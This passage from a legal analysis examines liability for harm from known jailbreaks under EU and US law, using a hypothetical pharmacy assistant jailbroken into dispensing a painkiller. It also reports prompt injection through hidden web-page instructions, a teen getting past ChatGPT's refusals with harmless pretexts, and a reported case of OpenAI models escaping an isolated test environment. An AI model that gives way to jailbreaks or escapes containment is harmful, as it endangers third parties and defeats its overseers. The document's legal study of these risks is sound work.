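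*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines establish who is responsible for modifications below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even though it did not make the change and the modifier has no duty to tell it. The exception is a company that releases the modified model under its own name. Orrick advises model providers to add the missing duties to their licences, such as prompt reports of any fine-tuning, audit rights, and compensation for fines that the customer's breach causes. Makers of open-source models have less freedom to add such terms, because the Act's exemptions require a licence that allows free use and modification. However, the Commission accepts narrow restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

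The rules for AI systems partly fill the gap. A pharmacy that fine-tunes a model and builds a high-risk product on it is the provider of that system, however much computing power the fine-tuning used. It will have to make the whole system resilient, including the part its fine-tuning weakened.

### Software as a defective product

The AI Act leads to fines and orders, which don't compensate injured people. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, lets them claim compensation for damage caused by defective products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

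The Directive counts software as a product. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist's open-source model is exempt, but a company's open-weight release may not be. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not covered. The airline passenger who relied on a chatbot's wrong answer about fares would therefore have no claim under the Directive.

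A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those that the Directive lists bear on jailbreaks:

- How the company presents the product. A provider that advertises its model's refusals raises what people may expect, and a clear warning may lower it.
- Reasonably foreseeable use, and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it, such as an ordering system.
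- Safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity.
- For a product whose whole purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. This could apply to a filter that a company sells as protection against jailbreaks.

A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant can't win just by showing that a newer model resists a jailbreak that an older one doesn't. Evidence that competitors already block a publicly known jailbreak should still help show what safety people are entitled to expect, because used this way it isn't the only reason for calling the product defective.

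The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective. A component can be intangible, and it can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A hosted model inside an assistant appears to fit that description.

### Continued control through updates

Under the older idea of product liability, a manufacturer was responsible for a product's condition when it left the factory. The Directive extends this responsibility to the time after sale while the manufacturer still controls the product. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else.

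A manufacturer's continuing control over a product affects its liability for known jailbreaks in three ways. First, courts may judge a product by the safety people could expect when it left the manufacturer's control, so they would judge a hosted model by current expectations rather than those at its release. Second, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but it loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. Third, a manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, but knowledge gained while it keeps control can count against it.

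That last defence depends on objective knowledge, so it doesn't matter whether the company's own staff had read about the jailbreak. If a technique appeared in a public report in March and the provider of a hosted model had done nothing by May, the provider would struggle to show that nobody could have discovered the weakness. The defence might still cover a previously unknown jailbreak, but it would be harder to argue for a provider that has publicly acknowledged that every model has some jailbreak.

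The law is less clear for open-weight models. Their makers can publish a repaired version but can't install it on anyone's machine. If publishing a new version counts as being able to supply updates, the makers still control the model and bear the legal consequences. If it doesn't, courts would judge the model as it was when the company released it, and would still consider any jailbreak that was already public by then.

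### A known jailbreak in the pharmacy's assistant

Suppose the pharmacy builds its assistant on a hosted model, and the provider knows of a jailbreak that works in 2 per cent of attempts. A customer uses the jailbreak to order a strong painkiller without a prescription. His sister takes some for a headache, not knowing what it is, and ends up in hospital.

The sister can claim against the pharmacy, because a company that develops a product for its own use, or puts its name on one, is a manufacturer. The assistant handed out a controlled medicine to someone who used a published jailbreak, and a court would probably find that this falls short of the safety people can expect from a pharmacy. The pharmacy can't defend itself by blaming the model, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components it chose to integrate.

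She can also claim against the model provider if the model was defective and made the assistant defective. The provider's best defence is that the assistant's design caused its defect. The pharmacy let the model dispatch medicines without a pharmacist's approval, and without that choice the jailbreak would have produced only text. The pharmacy would answer that the jailbreak made the model ignore the pharmacy's instructions. The Directive doesn't specify what happens when a component's weakness and the product's design both contribute, and courts could reasonably differ. The defence looks stronger if the provider warned customers not to connect the model to medicines, and weaker if it advertised the model for that use.

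Neither company can reduce its liability to the sister by blaming her brother, because a third party's act doesn't reduce it. This rule matters for jailbreaks, which nearly always involve a wrongdoer. If the brother had taken the tablets himself and claimed compensation, a court could reduce or refuse it because his own fault contributed to the harm.

The sister would have trouble proving a defect in a model she can't inspect, but the Directive makes this easier. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order either company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. That could include the provider's internal tests and any researcher's email about the jailbreak. If a company fails to disclose, the court presumes the product defective. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of Article 15 of the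 AI Act could help claimants once that article applies. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect is likely. The companies can rebut all these presumptions.

If the pharmacy instead bought a finished assistant and used it under the software firm's name, the software firm is the manufacturer. The pharmacy is at most a distributor, which is liable under the Directive only if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the pharmacy fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The pharmacy's decision to let the assistant handle controlled medicines may have been the worst mistake, but the sister would have to sue over it under ordinary national law, where she would usually need to prove fault.

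A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control also becomes a manufacturer, but it has a defence if the defect lies in a part it didn't change. So a pharmacy that fine-tunes an open-weight model can be liable for the refusals it weakened, however little computing power it used. On this point, the liability rule is much better than the Commission's guidelines at placing responsibility on whoever caused the weakness.

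### What each country has done

A directive binds member states, which have to write it into national law. Until they do, an injured person generally can't rely on it directly against a company. The deadline for the Product Liability Directive is 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found countries at very different stages.

| Stage in late summer 2026 | Countries |
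|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law exists | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Of the countries with draft laws, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along and expected to adopt them in the autumn. In a country that misses the deadline, courts would have to apply the older rules, interpreting them in line with the Directive as far as they can. The sister's claim might then depend on where she lives.

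The Directive mostly forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, but some differences will remain. Finland will not let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, so a provider would be liable there even for an entirely new jailbreak. Germany keeps that defence. Finland and Sweden also propose making it easier for claimants to use the presumption for technically difficult cases. Reed Smith thinks this may conflict with the Directive.

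Products that reached the market before the cut-off date stay under the old rules. Gibson Dunn warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new rules, which could happen quickly for hosted models that change every few months.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

The Directive does not cover harm to a company's reputation, but general national law can. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, which had wrongly linked two publishers to subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the falsehood as ordinary and the court's theory of liability as unusual. The court issued an interim injunction against repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

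German law had long given search engines some protection because they only point to what others have written. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), a Munich court refused to extend this protection to Google's AI Overviews because they use their own words and contain claims that appear in no source, and because victims would otherwise have no remedy. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers themselves. The ruling, which became widely known in June, is not final, and Security Management (2026) reports that Google will appeal.

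The case involved no jailbreak, and Google both made the model and ran the product, so the court didn't have to divide responsibility between two firms. Its reasoning suggests that the company that publishes the answer is responsible. If the pharmacy's assistant told customers that a rival sold counterfeit pills, the statement would reach them as the pharmacy's own, whichever company had trained the model. In *AI and Liability* (2026), a comment on the ruling, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues for the same rule in general, that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it.

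A jailbreak would complicate this. If an attacker gets the assistant to make a false statement and nobody else sees it, the rival suffers little harm. If the attacker posts a screenshot, the pharmacy can fairly argue that the attacker published the statement. The reasoning fits better when a hidden instruction in a web page makes the assistant repeat the falsehood to ordinary customers, because they would have no reason to doubt that it came from the pharmacy.

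### Either firm may have to pay in full

European law follows the usual division of responsibility between providers and deployers most closely when it assigns tasks. Model providers must document and test their models, and deployers of high-risk systems will have to oversee those systems and stop using them if they become dangerous. The ban on sexual images requires providers to correct circumvention of their safeguards, and it punishes deployers only if they themselves use the system to make such images. Component makers likewise have a defence if the fault lies in the design of the product that contains their component.

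European law differs from the division of responsibility between model provider and deployer because it places the company that builds the product between the two. That company chooses the setting, as a deployer does. But the AI Act will also make it responsible for the resilience of a high-risk system even though it can't repair the underlying model, and the Directive makes it liable for defects in that model. A business that only uses a finished product has far lighter duties than the division gives deployers, unless the product is high-risk.

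The largest departure is that, under the Directive, companies liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable, meaning that the victim may claim the whole sum from any of them. If the sister's damage is €200,000 and a court would attribute 70 per cent to the model provider and 30 per cent to the pharmacy, she can still collect the full €200,000 from the pharmacy, or from the provider if the pharmacy is bankrupt. If the provider is based outside the EU, she may also be able to claim from its authorised representative or an importer there.

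The division then matters only between the two firms. A pharmacy that has paid €200,000 may pursue the provider under national law and might recover €140,000. A clause in the provider's terms making the pharmacy "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes can't limit what the sister may claim from the provider, but it may well be effective between the companies, depending on national law. The Directive lets a small software supplier have the company that integrates its component waive its right to recover, and large model providers will presumably seek the same by contract. A pharmacy that signs such a clause could end up paying the provider's €140,000 as well as its own €60,000.

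## Liability and contracts in common-law countries

In common-law countries such as the United States, Canada and England, judges have developed much of the law on compensation case by case. Older cases include disputes between tyre makers and car makers over harm from tyres fitted to cars, and between drug companies and doctors over harm from prescribed drugs. No court appears to have decided who pays when a known jailbreak works on one company's model inside another company's product, so lawyers have to argue from those older cases. Most AI lawsuits so far are American, and the rules vary from state to state.

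The brother used a known jailbreak to get a painkiller from the pharmacy's AI assistant, and his sister ended up in hospital. Suppose they live in an American state.

### Defective design

Most American states use one of two tests for a defective design, and some combine them. A product fails the consumer-expectations test if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. It fails the risk-utility test if its maker could have reduced the risk with a reasonable alternative design. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, rely on customers' expectations in their suit against OpenAI.

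A known jailbreak gives a claimant good evidence under the risk-utility test. When Barton-Cooper tested a jailbreak template, some companies' models blocked it while others still answered, so a safer design evidently existed. The provider can reply that a safer model would cost more or refuse more legitimate requests.

The result may depend on what customers do with the model. In the earlier example, the provider's fix cost $2 million a year for 1,000 pharmacies. It would prevent about $361 million of harm if all the pharmacies kept their ordering tools, but only about $3.6 million if they all removed them. If the fix cost $20 million instead, it would clearly be worth the money if they kept the tools, but not if they removed them. A court would have to decide what the provider should have expected its customers to connect to the model.

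The pharmacy's assistant is also a product, and it too had an alternative design, in which a pharmacist approves each order. The model and the assistant can both be defective in design.

Courts will probably treat the weakness as a design defect, because a weakness shared by every copy of the model is typical of a design problem. A claimant might still call it a manufacturing defect, meaning that the product departs from its maker's intended design. The maker's care would then be irrelevant, and a provider that trained its model to refuse didn't intend it to answer.

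These rules apply only to products. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, May 2025), the judge treated the Character.AI chatbot app as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

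An assistant that can dispatch medicine without a check is fairly clearly on the design side of that line. A jailbroken answer that contains dangerous instructions is harder, because the claimant would complain about both the words and the safeguards that let them through. If a court decides there is no product, the claimant can still sue for negligence but must prove that the company was careless. This is easier if the company had received a report of the jailbreak and done nothing.

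### Warnings before and after the sale

A product can be defective because its maker didn't warn about a danger, but the claimant must show that the missing warning caused the harm. In the Florida case, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that claimants can't show this if they already knew the risks or never read the warning that came with the product. A provider could therefore defend itself against the pharmacy by proving that the pharmacy had read about the jailbreak elsewhere.

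Many jailbreaks become known only after the provider has released the model. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, says that a seller must warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. It lists four conditions, which a hosted model meets much more easily than an open-weight one:

| Condition | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
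|---|---|---|
| The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk | Yes, once someone reports a serious jailbreak | Yes, once someone reports a serious jailbreak |
| It can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know | Yes, it has their account details | Mostly not |
| It can reach them with a warning they can act on | Yes, they can switch off tools | Only through a public notice |
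| The risk justifies the cost of warning | Depends on what customers have connected | The same, but the notice also reaches attackers |

Not every state recognises this duty to warn. The Restatement also does not generally require a seller to recall or repair a product it has already sold, unless the government orders it to. A provider might therefore argue that it only has to warn its customers about the jailbreak, but this argument is weak for a hosted model, because the provider runs the model again for each request. A court could reasonably treat each request as a new supply of the product and ask whether its design was safe at that time, though no court seems to have considered this.

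Even a clear warning doesn't excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safe.

### Relying on an informed intermediary

A drug company usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, whom courts call learned intermediaries. Courts apply a similar rule to companies that sell chemicals and other materials to knowledgeable buyers, who are better placed to warn the people who use the finished goods.

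A model provider can make the same argument. It has no contact with the pharmacy's customers, and a customer can do little with a warning that an unnamed jailbreak works 2 per cent of the time, but the pharmacy can remove the ordering tool. So it makes sense for the provider to warn the pharmacy and for the pharmacy to protect everyone else, including people like the sister, who never used the assistant.

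But the provider can rely on the pharmacy only if it has told the pharmacy what it knows. In Hollis v. Dow Corning, a 1995 case about a ruptured breast implant, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the manufacturer couldn't avoid liability by relying on the surgeon, because it hadn't warned the surgeon adequately. A provider would have the same problem if its confidentiality agreements stopped researchers from publishing and it sent customers no warnings of its own.

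The pharmacy must also be able to understand the warning. Doctors train for years to weigh a drug's risks, but the staff of a three-person pharmacy have no such training in software. A provider that sells to anyone with a credit card can't assume its customers have much expertise, but it can compensate by giving them a plain instruction, such as not to let the model dispatch medicine without human approval.

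### Google and the rule for component suppliers

If the sister sued the model's provider, the provider would probably reply that it had sold only a component. American law makes a component supplier liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

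The Florida judge applied this rule to Google. Megan Garcia had sued Google and the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 following months of conversations with the app's chatbots. The company's founders had previously developed language models at Google.

At this stage the judge had to take Garcia's allegations as true. Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and computing services without which the app "wouldn't be a product". The judge found this enough for the claim to go ahead. Alleging only that the app used technology similar to what Google had made public would not have shown that Google supplied a component. The judge contrasted Garcia's claim with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the car maker, and the court had held that this alone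 was not substantial participation.

She also let Garcia claim that Google had knowingly assisted the app company's wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge, so a company that merely ignored warning signs is not liable. Garcia pointed to internal Google reports about the dangers of its models. The help must also be substantial, and generic services available to everyone don't count. A provider that knew about the jailbreak would probably be safe from this claim if it sold the pharmacy only ordinary access to a hosted model, but it might not be if it built the pharmacy a customised service.

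Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed Character.AI's app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Goldman criticized the decision to let the suit proceed, writing in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the tragic facts and novel technology had flummoxed the judge.

No court tested the allegations. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case. The companies also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The ruling shows that a claim against a model supplier can survive the first attempt to dismiss it. It doesn't establish that Google supplied a defective component, and other courts don't have to follow it.

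For a known jailbreak, the more promising argument is that the model itself was defective, because the claimant then doesn't need to show that the provider helped build the product. The provider would compare its model to steel, which is not defective just because a customer builds a bad bridge with it. That comparison would work if the assistant had failed only because the pharmacy wrote a careless system prompt. It is weaker if the same jailbreak works in every product that uses the model, and weaker still if the provider advertised the model's refusals.

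The substantial-participation rule can discourage useful help. If a provider's engineers review the pharmacy's ordering tool, they may find the flaw, but they also give the sister's lawyer evidence of participation, so a cautious legal department might tell them not to do the review. The comparison with the car seats suggests that ordinary technical support is safe, but the limit is unclear. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) proposes also considering each company's expertise, the uses and risks that a supplier should foresee, and the stage at which safety measures are most efficient. That stage is usually training for a training-level defect, and it is product design for an unsafe ordering tool.

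### Misuse and the Raine case

Makers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. Car makers, for example, know that some drivers will speed and crash. As under the EU's AI Act, a company can hardly call a jailbreak unforeseeable once someone has reported it.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide and gave him instructions, and that he sometimes got past its refusals by offering a harmless pretext. This resembles a jailbreak, although he was not attacking anyone.

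On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. OpenAI therefore knew of a failure pattern by August 2025, but Adam died that April, so the court will have to consider what the company knew, or should have known, before his death.

OpenAI answered in November, arguing that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The company said he had broken its terms, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. It also cited a clause in which users agree not to rely on the output as their only source of truth. OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times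 and that he had a long history of suicidal thoughts (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI's arguments about causation could succeed if the full chat records support them. Its argument from its terms of use seems weaker. Prohibiting a use shows that the company foresaw it, and a rule buried in the terms does little to protect a 16-year-old in distress. Courts are also generally reluctant to hold minors to contracts. The boy's conduct could still reduce the compensation, since most American states let a jury compare the victim's fault with the maker's.

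In February 2026 a California Superior Court judge coordinated the Raine suit with others against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT was defective or caused Adam Raine's death. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) counts 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October, including separate suits by the attorneys general of eight states. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, and some complaints allege that its guardrails are easy to circumvent. Accusing a company of unfounded safety claims would suit cases about known jailbreaks, because the state can compare what the company told the public with the jailbreak reports it had received.

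The misuse defence is weaker against someone who never used the product. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Both estates are suing OpenAI. Adams broke no terms of service and can't be accused of misusing ChatGPT. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge let the Soelberg estate's case continue alongside the Adams estate's, partly because the two deaths may have had different causes. The judge didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

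The sister in the pharmacy example is in the same position, though her brother's crime may reduce what she collects. A company can argue that a deliberate crime by someone else breaks the chain of causation, unless the crime was foreseeable. Many states also let the jury assign a share of the fault to the criminal, and some make each defendant pay only its own share. Suppose her loss is $200,000, and the jury assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the brother, 35 per cent to the provider and 15 per cent to the pharmacy. In such a state she collects $100,000 from the two companies together and has to pursue her brother for the rest. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive she could collect the full $200,000 from either company.

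### Air Canada and the deployer's own words

Moffatt v. Air Canada is one of the few disputes about a chatbot that have ended in a decision. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a flight after his grandmother's death and apply for the bereavement fare later. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund.

In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page. The airline had to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

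The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal had no reason to consider who had made the chatbot or whether its maker should share the cost. The case also didn't involve a jailbreak. A customer who tricks a chatbot into promising a cheap fare can't claim to have reasonably relied on the promise, so the tribunal's reasoning applies only to people whom the chatbot misled.

An airline that wanted to recover $812 from a software supplier would spend far more than that on lawyers. Deployers will therefore usually bear small losses themselves, whatever the law says about the supplier's share. A provider whose model causes a small loss at each of a thousand companies may never be sued.

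### Strict liability for developers

Some legal scholars want developers to be liable regardless of fault. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil, who teaches at the University of Houston, compares frontier AI companies to keepers of wild animals. Such keepers, like people who blast with explosives, are liable even if they take reasonable precautions, because the activity remains dangerous. Weil argues that OpenAI's break-in fits this description. The company had alignment training, an isolated test environment and a rule against such conduct, and its models still got out.

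His other main reason is that fault is hard to prove. A victim would have to show what reasonable care in training a frontier model is, when developers themselves can't verify that a model is aligned and the defendant holds the evidence. For harms too large for any company to pay for, he would add compulsory insurance and punitive damages based on the uninsurable risk the company created.

Negligence is much easier to prove for a known jailbreak. The claimant can point to a dated report, a delay in responding to it, and a competitor whose model resists the same technique. Strict liability would change the result mostly for jailbreaks that nobody had reported.

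Weil supports bills introduced in Rhode Island and New York that would make the developer pay when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or was careless. This usually wouldn't make the developer strictly liable for a jailbreak, because a person who jailbreaks a model usually intends the result. The pharmacy was probably careless as well. The developer would pay without proof of fault mainly in cases such as prompt injection, where an outsider hijacks the assistant of an innocent user at a careful company.

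Porcaro (2026) of Duke Law School, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, also argues for strict liability by analogy with blasting, but would apply it to different parties. He suggests making a model's host and user jointly liable for harm from testing or using the model. A cloud platform that runs someone else's open-weight model could then have to pay for a weakness it didn't create, while the company that trained the model might pay nothing. The host would at least have a strong reason to check models before offering them. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have mostly reserved this rule for physical harm, so they would have to extend it to cover data theft and financial loss.

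John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted in JURIST, objects that strict liability compensates for visible harm but discourages AI systems whose larger benefits are hard to see. A developer facing unlimited claims for every jailbreak might have its model refuse questions on whole subjects, and people who needed those answers could not sue for the loss.

### A negligence rule adapted to models

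In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. He also thinks its flexibility suits models that can act as speakers, tools and agents. He proposes that courts compensate people for financial or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. He also wants courts to adopt a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability. If a model does something like a crime, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

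Under the second proposal, if a model gives out weapon instructions after its provider promised that it would refuse, a claimant could argue that the model fell short of legitimate expectations. The provider would answer that nobody can legitimately expect a model to withstand every attack, and that it has said so publicly. That argument is reasonable for a new technique that took experts weeks to find, but not for one that has been on social media for months.

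Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. As discussed earlier in connection with warnings, a provider has reasons to avoid creating a record. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and that governments or independent experts need the power to check developers' work in advance. His concern about discouraging investigation applies equally to Hawley's bill, described next, which punishes developers for what they knew.

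### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in early October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards to an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack.

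This comes close to the usual division of responsibility between provider and deployer. A provider that left a reported hacking jailbreak unfixed would struggle to show that its safeguards were reasonable. But the bill covers only hacking, not the painkiller or weapon instructions.

Other proposals go further or in the opposite direction:

| Proposal | What it would do | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
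| Trump America AI Act (Senator Blackburn) | Let victims sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty; treat deployers who substantially modify or intentionally misuse a product as developers | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Representative Trahan) | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft, October 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care proposal | Let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions; block some state AI laws | Negotiations, September 2026 |
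| RISE Act (Senator Lummis) | Protect developers from some suits when professionals use their AI | Introduced, June 2025 |

Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes Blackburn's draft, which would also make developers and deployers jointly liable where both contributed to the harm. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports on Trahan's bill, which would help people in the sister's position. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story, considers the Senate proposal unlikely to become law because President Trump has said that existing powers are adequate. Hawley is also at odds with the White House, and with much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). None of these proposals appears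 to have become law.

The RISE Act would turn something like the learned-intermediary rule into a statute. It would protect a developer when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI to serve a client, as long as the developer publishes documentation of the model's limits and keeps it up to date. That is a fair exchange if the documentation covers known jailbreaks. The Act wouldn't protect the provider in the pharmacy case, because the pharmacy's customers use the assistant without a professional in between. In April 2026, OpenAI supported a bill that would limit liability for mass harm, though it later backed away. That bill is more concerning because mass harm includes harm from jailbreaks that unlock weapon instructions, which deployers can do the least about.

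### What providers' contracts require

Until legislators act, providers and deployers divide costs largely by contract. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 are typical. OpenAI supplied the service "as is", without a general promise of quality, and capped liability at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. The customer had to cover third-party claims arising from its own applications or from breaches of OpenAI's policies, while OpenAI agreed to cover claims that its service infringed intellectual property.

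Under terms like these, the provider takes on the risk of copyright claims, which it can estimate, but not the risk of injury from a jailbreak. Providers revise their terms often, and large customers negotiate their own, so a deployer has to read the version it signs. The updated terms Dickinson Wright describes suggest that providers are not becoming more generous.

Providers also set rules for risky uses. The 2025 version of Anthropic's usage policy required a qualified professional to review AI advice on matters such as healthcare before it reached consumers, and required the business to disclose its use of AI. A pharmacy that lets its assistant advise patients without a pharmacist's review would break the first requirement. If it has also promised to cover claims that arise from breaches, it must pay the provider's legal fees as well as its own. The review requirement is sensible and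 would have stopped much of the harm in these examples. It would be fairer if the provider checked whether customers follow it, at least when their prompts plainly describe a medical product.

The contracts usually omit protections that a pharmacy would want, such as a promise to report known jailbreaks, permission to test its own assistant, a deadline for repairs, and a higher liability cap if the provider hides a failure. A hospital chain might negotiate some of these, but a small pharmacy accepts the standard terms.

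### Shared-responsibility tables

Cloud computing companies have long published tables that divide security work between themselves and their customers. Amazon's version makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud (its buildings, machines and basic software) and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud (such as the customer's data and passwords). The frameworks from CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance adapt the idea to AI.

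The division suits cloud computing because the parts are fairly separate. If a customer leaves its files open to the public, Amazon's buildings play no part in the exposure. The parts are less separate in a jailbreak, because the provider's training and the pharmacy's ordering tool both contribute to the same harmful order.

A table also has no legal force between the companies unless their contract adopts it. If CoSAI's table makes the provider accountable for the model's weaknesses but the contract makes the pharmacy solely responsible, the contract will normally prevail between the two. The table might help the sister more, because courts often treat industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, and a provider that endorsed the table would find it awkward to deny responsibility for the model's weaknesses.

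### Why a contract can't remove the sister's claim

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. The sister didn't agree to one, so she can sue the provider even if the pharmacy promised not to. Contracts with users also have limits. In England, for instance, a business can't use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Blackburn's draft would make terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability.

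The contract can still determine who bears the cost in the end. Suppose the sister's loss is again $200,000, and a jury divides the fault 70/30 between provider and pharmacy, as in the European example. Leaving the brother aside, suppose also that state law lets her collect the full amount from either company. The pharmacy pays the provider $24,000 a year.

| Contract between the companies | Sister receives | Provider finally pays | Pharmacy finally pays |
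|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about liability | $200,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| Provider's liability to the pharmacy capped at a year's fees | $200,000 | $24,000 | $176,000 |
| Pharmacy covers all outsiders' claims | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Pharmacy covers all claims but is bankrupt | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

In the second row, the sister sues the pharmacy, which then tries to recover the provider's share. If she sues the provider instead, the cap does not reduce what she can collect, and the provider can recover only the pharmacy's $60,000 unless another clause gives it more. Real clauses are often ambiguous, and some courts refuse to enforce a promise to cover another company's negligence unless the wording is very clear.

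In the third row, the provider caused most of the harm but pays nothing. The law would have made each company pay for its own failure, but the contract overrides that and removes much of the provider's financial reason to fix the jailbreak.

The last row shows a limit on how far a provider can safely take this. A promise from a three-person pharmacy is worth only what the pharmacy owns or has insured. A provider with thousands of small customers and one unrepaired jailbreak could face many claims at once, just when those customers are least able to keep their promises. The provider could require them to carry insurance, but an insurer that knew about the jailbreak would charge more or refuse cover.

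## Safety cases for the model and for its use

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A company normally writes it before anyone uses the system, whereas lawsuits and contracts mostly settle who pays after a jailbreak has done harm. The nuclear industry used safety cases first, and Britain's petrochemical, military and railway sectors adopted them later, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a plan for a study of AI in ambulance services. If the model provider and the pharmacy each wrote a safety case, each would have to state in advance what it expects the other to do.

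### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a broad claim, which is divided into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The argument explains why the smaller claims together establish the broad one. The assumptions are whatever must be true for the argument to work but has not been shown.

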